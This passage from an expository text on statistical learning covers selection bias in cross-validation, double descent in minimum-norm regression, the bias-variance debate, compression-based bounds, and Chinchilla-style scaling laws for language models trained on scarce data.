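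Nested cross-validation corrects only for choices made inside the loop. Trying many classification methods and reporting the best result adds a second optimistic bias on top of the one from tuning. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* examines this bias using 124 classifier variants. In principle, the choice of method could go inside the loop too, but this takes a great deal of computation.

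With plenty of data, a test set is simpler. The learner sets some cases aside, makes every choice without them, and scores only the final predictor on them. For 0–1 loss and 1,000 test cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the score within 4.3 percentage points of the true risk with 95% probability, however many classes the learner tried. This works only if the test cases play no part in any choice; otherwise they become another validation sample. Varma and Simon point out that the researchers who introduced one of the two classifiers had chosen its setting using both the test error and the cross-validated error.

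### Confidence intervals after selection

Selection also affects intervals for the fitted coefficients. In the noise example, an ordinary 95% interval for the mean excludes the true value in 5% of all samples, but in 32% of the samples where leave-one-out selects the class of all constants. An interval computed from a fresh sample after selection again excludes the true value 5% of the time, which is a good reason to split the data when the coefficients matter more than the predictions.

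Some methods also correct the interval without splitting the data. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) constructs such an interval for a learner that chooses among several estimates of a treatment's effect. The method works out how the estimates vary together and which one the selection rule would choose for each possible combination of their values, so the interval includes the uncertainty from the choice. The guarantee holds in large samples and requires a fixed, finite list of candidates.

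Correcting the winner's estimate directly is harder. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies this for randomised experiments in which the experimenter picks the best-looking treatment. The uncorrected estimate was furthest off with small samples, noisy outcomes and nearly tied treatments. In those conditions, some resampling corrections overshot and made the winner look worse than it was, and the most aggressive could increase the mean squared error.

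"Nested cross-validation" is also the name of a method that Bates and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) is about speeding it up. The method repeats the whole cross-validation procedure many times to produce an interval for the risk of a fitted predictor, because a single run doesn't show how uncertain its estimate is. The interval is for a learner whose penalty is already fixed, so it does not by itself account for choosing the penalty on the same data.

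## Does the trade-off hold for models with more parameters than data?

A neural network is a predictor made of layers of simple units, with an adjustable weight on each connection. Many neural networks have far more weights than training cases, yet they often fit the training data perfectly and still predict well. The 20-variable example would suggest that a learner should never choose a class with more parameters than training cases, because the regression on all 20 variables predicted very badly when there were barely more cases than variables.

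*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment that drew attention to this puzzle. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on images with random labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, so the class of predictors they can represent must be rich enough to reproduce pure noise. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks had low error on new images. The error was only slightly higher without the usual regularisation, which gives up some fit for a simpler predictor.

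In 2019, Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal described a pattern they called double descent. As a model class grows, test error first falls and then rises, as the classical trade-off predicts. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They reported this pattern for neural networks, decision trees and linear regression. Linear regression is simple enough for us to calculate the whole curve.

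### Least squares with more variables than cases

When there are more variables than cases, infinitely many regressions fit the training data exactly. They all have zero empirical risk, so ERM needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This preference doesn't have to be programmed, because gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to lower the training loss, ends at this solution if every coefficient starts at zero (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*).

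They give the excess risk for large samples in terms of the ratio γ of variables to cases. The inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the true relation is linear. Write r² for the sum of the squared true coefficients and σ² for the noise variance. The excess risk approaches

$$\sigma^2\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\quad(\gamma<1), \qquad\qquad r^2\left(1-\frac1\gamma\right)+\sigma^2\frac{1}{\gamma-1}\quad(\gamma>1)$$

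Suppose r² = 5 and σ² = 1, so that always predicting zero has an excess risk of 5. The last column uses a standard formula for ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

| Variables per case | Missed signal | Noise | Excess risk | Sum of squared fitted coefficients | Excess risk, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 2.0 |
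| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

The peak comes from noise, as we can see with a sample of one case. With one variable, the fitted coefficient is y/x, which is enormous if x is close to zero. With p variables, the minimum-norm solution divides by the sum of the p squared inputs, which is rarely close to zero when p is large. For Gaussian inputs, the noise adds an infinite amount to the expected excess risk when p is 1 or 2, and σ²/(p − 2) when p is larger. With ten variables, it adds σ²/8.

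When the number of variables p is close to the number of training cases n, some combination of the variables hardly varies in the training data, so fitting the noise exactly takes huge coefficients along that combination. Adding variables beyond n gives the learner more ways to fit the noise, so it can use many small coefficients instead.

With n cases, the data determine the coefficients in only n of p directions. The minimum-norm solution is zero in all the others, so it misses a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal. In this example, the excess risk falls to a second minimum of about 3.5 when p/n is 1.8, which is still higher than at the start of the curve. It then climbs back towards 5 as the estimated coefficients shrink to zero.

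Hastie and colleagues also proved that, with inputs like these, ridge regression with the best penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio, and that leave-one-out cross-validation finds this penalty in large samples. The ridge column has no peak, so the peak is due as much to a lack of regularisation as to the number of variables.

Each row of the table is a different problem, because the same total signal is spread over more variables. The 20-variable example keeps the problem fixed. With ten cases, the exact formulas of Belkin and colleagues give an expected excess risk of 1.25 for M\* (five variables), 8 for eight variables, infinity for nine to eleven, 10.2 for twelve and 1.6 for all twenty. More data can also increase this risk. For the regression on all twenty variables, it rises from 1.6 with 10 cases to 18.1 with 18.

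With nine cases or fewer, the class of all 20 variables does better than M\*. The earlier conclusion that larger classes containing h\* always have a higher total error than M\* therefore needs qualifying. It holds when there are enough cases to use ordinary least squares in both classes. The exception has little practical value here, because predicting zero does better than both classes at those sample sizes.

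### When the best class lies beyond the peak

Adding variables can help if they keep reducing the approximation error. In another of Hastie and colleagues' examples, there are always more useful variables to add, and the signal missing from the first γn variables is 5(1 + γ)^(−1.5). With noise variance 1, the lowest excess risk before the peak is 4.93, at about 0.1 variables per case. Beyond the peak it falls to 4.33, at about 3.5 variables per case, so an unregularised learner should choose a class with several times more variables than cases. But with the best ridge penalty the minimum is 3.67, at just over 1 variable per case, so a moderate class with good regularisation has lower excess risk than a very large one without it.

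Even larger classes predict better if the variables are all noisy measurements of the same few things. Suppose a house's price depends on 20 hidden qualities, and every recorded variable is a mix of these qualities plus some measurement error. Each new variable helps average out the errors in the others. Hastie and colleagues found that beyond the threshold the excess risk keeps falling as more variables are added, and that with very many variables the best ridge penalty is zero.

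The minimum-norm preference suits this problem because the signal lies in the directions where the inputs vary most. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that minimum-norm regression can be nearly optimal under explicit conditions on how the inputs vary together. Much less is certain for deep networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that double descent still lacks a complete theory, although researchers have worked it out rigorously for linear regression and some related models.

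### What double descent refutes

The split of excess risk into approximation and estimation error is an identity, so it still holds under double descent. In the table, the class contains h\* at every ratio, so the approximation error is zero and all of the excess risk is estimation error, even when it reaches 10.5.

Parameter count and VC dimension don't predict the estimation error once a model has more parameters than data points. The VC bounds are still true, but they cover every predictor that minimises the empirical risk, however the learner breaks ties. Some of those predictors are terrible, because the learner can add arbitrarily large coefficients in any direction that the data don't constrain. The bounds have to allow for these predictors, so they are too loose to predict the error of a method that avoids them.

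Sterkenburg and colleagues explain a further obstacle that arises when labels are noisy. Suppose even the best possible classifier is wrong on 20% of new cases. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of at least 20%, so the gap is at least 20 percentage points however large the sample. The usual argument bounds the estimation error by twice the largest such gap in the class, so the bound here is at least 40 points, even if the classifier is almost as good as the best one.

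Sterkenburg and colleagues use "benign interpolation" to mean fitting the training data perfectly and still predicting well. They conclude that it doesn't contradict the classical theorems, because the conditions of those theorems don't hold. Hold-out selection is unaffected, since its guarantee depends on the number of fitted predictors, not on how many parameters each has.

### Is the older theory misleading?

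Neal argues that the bias-variance trade-off is wrong, at least as textbooks present it. Error can be split into bias and variance, but this doesn't mean that one must rise when the other falls. In his experiments, both fell as networks became wider. He traces the belief in the trade-off largely to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, who wrote that variance increases with the number of hidden units. In their own experiment on handwritten digits, variance fell over roughly the last two thirds of the range of network sizes, which they attributed to problems with training. Someone who believed the textbook account would choose too small a network.

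Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, defend the older view by arguing that parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity. They repeated the 2019 experiment on decision trees with 10,000 images of digits. The original procedure first gave a single tree more and more leaves, then averaged more and more fully grown trees. Both steps add parameters, but averaging reduces variance. The peak appeared where the procedure switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

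They found a similar switch in linear regression. Once there are more variables than the n observations, the minimum-norm solution is the same as ordinary least squares on n new variables, each a combination of the original ones. Adding more original variables improves these combinations but doesn't increase the number of coefficients that the learner fits to the outcomes.

An effective number of parameters has been proposed as a better measure than the raw count for methods that predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes. It equals the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs and multiplied by the number of training examples, n. For a method that averages the k nearest neighbours, this gives n/k.

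With 100 cases in the earlier regression table, 50 variables count as 100 effective parameters and 110 variables count as 1,000, but 1,000 variables count as only 11. On both sides of the peak, the noise part of the excess risk is σ² times the number of effective parameters divided by n. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against that number of parameters, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

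The effective number of parameters doesn't determine the risk alone. In the same example, 50 variables and 200 variables both count as 100 effective parameters, but their excess risks are 1 and 3.5, because the larger class misses half the signal. The measure also depends on the fitting method and the inputs, so unlike VC dimension, it isn't a property of the class alone. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, which caused the controversy.

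Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that decades-old bounds already explain the behaviour of deep networks if the learner combines a flexible class with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some predictors that doesn't rule out the rest. In one demonstration, he fitted polynomials to three kinds of data. At every sample size, a degree-15 polynomial with heavier penalties on higher powers did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial.

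One of the bounds he relies on gives each predictor h a weight P(h) before the learner sees any data, with weights that sum to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor satisfies

$$L(h) \le L_N(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta}{2N}}$$

This bound resembles the one for a finite class, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of the logarithm of the number of predictors. If predictors with short descriptions get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the length of the compressed file in bits, times ln 2. With a million cases and a network that compresses to 10,000 bytes, the risk is at most 0.17 above the training error with 95% confidence, no matter how many parameters the network has.

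However, the bound can't explain why a perfect fit to noisy labels is harmless. If 20% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, a predictor that reproduces them all has to encode which ones were flipped, which takes at least about 0.72 bits per case. The square root in the bound is then at least 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing better than a coin flip. It works for networks that can be compressed to far fewer bits per case.

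Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of a single predictor, whereas in the classical theory a theorem connects the simplicity of a class to its guarantee. A single predictor's simplicity depends on the language chosen to describe it, and the newer explanations also need the assumption that simple predictors suit the data. Hastie and colleagues' examples support this. With many more variables than cases, the same preference for small coefficients is almost useless when the inputs are independent and works well when the inputs all measure a few hidden qualities. So the learner needs prior knowledge here, just as it does to order a chain of classes.

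### The same two errors in language models

Language models show the two kinds of error at a much larger scale. They predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and their loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, where N is now the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

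$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that E is the unpredictability of language itself, the second term is the loss added by too small a model, and the third is the loss added by too little data. The second term corresponds to approximation error and the third to estimation error. The match isn't exact because these models see each token only once, so fewer tokens also mean less training, and the data term includes some optimisation error.

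The data term in this law doesn't depend on the size of the model, unlike in the VC bounds. According to the law, a larger model is always better for a given amount of data, and only computation limits its size. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. The table uses their constants A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, with the slightly more precise exponents 0.336 and 0.283 from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024).

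| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.058 | 0.232 | 0.290 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.092 | 0.150 | 0.242 |

The language model Gopher was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and beat it on a wide range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, and their results led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, doubling the size of the model takes four times the computation, because the number of tokens doubles too.

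*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for a fixed training budget. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, which favours smaller models. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* considers a model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 276 billion tokens, that will process 200 billion more in use. A model of 5.4 billion parameters trained on 367 billion tokens reaches the same loss with 2.6% less total computation. This matters more for heavily used models, and some developers train on 2,000 tokens per parameter.

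### Does the largest model win when data are scarce?

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that training compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows about 3%. They asked how to train a model with plenty of compute but only 200 million tokens, which means repeating the same text many times.

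Even after Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model size, their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a higher loss than one with 600 million. They then also tuned the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, much as a ridge penalty does. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change the loss fell steadily with size, and a curve fitted to four model sizes extrapolated to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The largest class isn't always best, even with the right penalty. In the example with endless useful variables, the best ridge regression had only about as many variables as cases.

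Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found the same pattern with 100 million tokens. Regularisation reduced the loss much more than increasing the model's size did. Stronger weight decay, tuned together with the other settings, cut the loss of a model with 257 million parameters from 3.88 to 3.42. Then increasing the size to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss only to 3.35.

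They also showed that the Chinchilla law fits such data poorly because it implies that extra data reduce the loss by the same amount for every model, while in their experiments the reduction grew with model size. Their alternative formula lets the terms for model size and data interact, and its typical error was less than a third as large. Under this formula, a larger model still never does worse, but scarce data limit how much increasing model size can reduce the loss.

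Lovelace and colleagues instead add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of repeat passes times the number of parameters per distinct token. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the penalty by about 70%. They then trained the models that three scaling laws recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

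| Scaling law | Parameters | Passes over the data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeated tokens as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Earlier law with diminishing returns from repetition | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The largest of the three models performed best because it repeated the data least. But the compute budget was enough for a single pass over the data with a model of 6.7 billion parameters, so the size given by the best law was well below the largest possible. The size given by the Chinchilla law was such a poor choice that the extra computation was wasted, since the model it gave for half the budget had a perplexity of 18.95.

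All these experiments are small by current standards, and Xu and colleagues caution that theirs used at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens. At this scale, several smaller models can beat one large model. Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of just three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each and got a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

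Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight models. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and beat the 3.43 limit. The class of 300-million-parameter models therefore contained a better predictor than direct training was expected to find in a class of any size.
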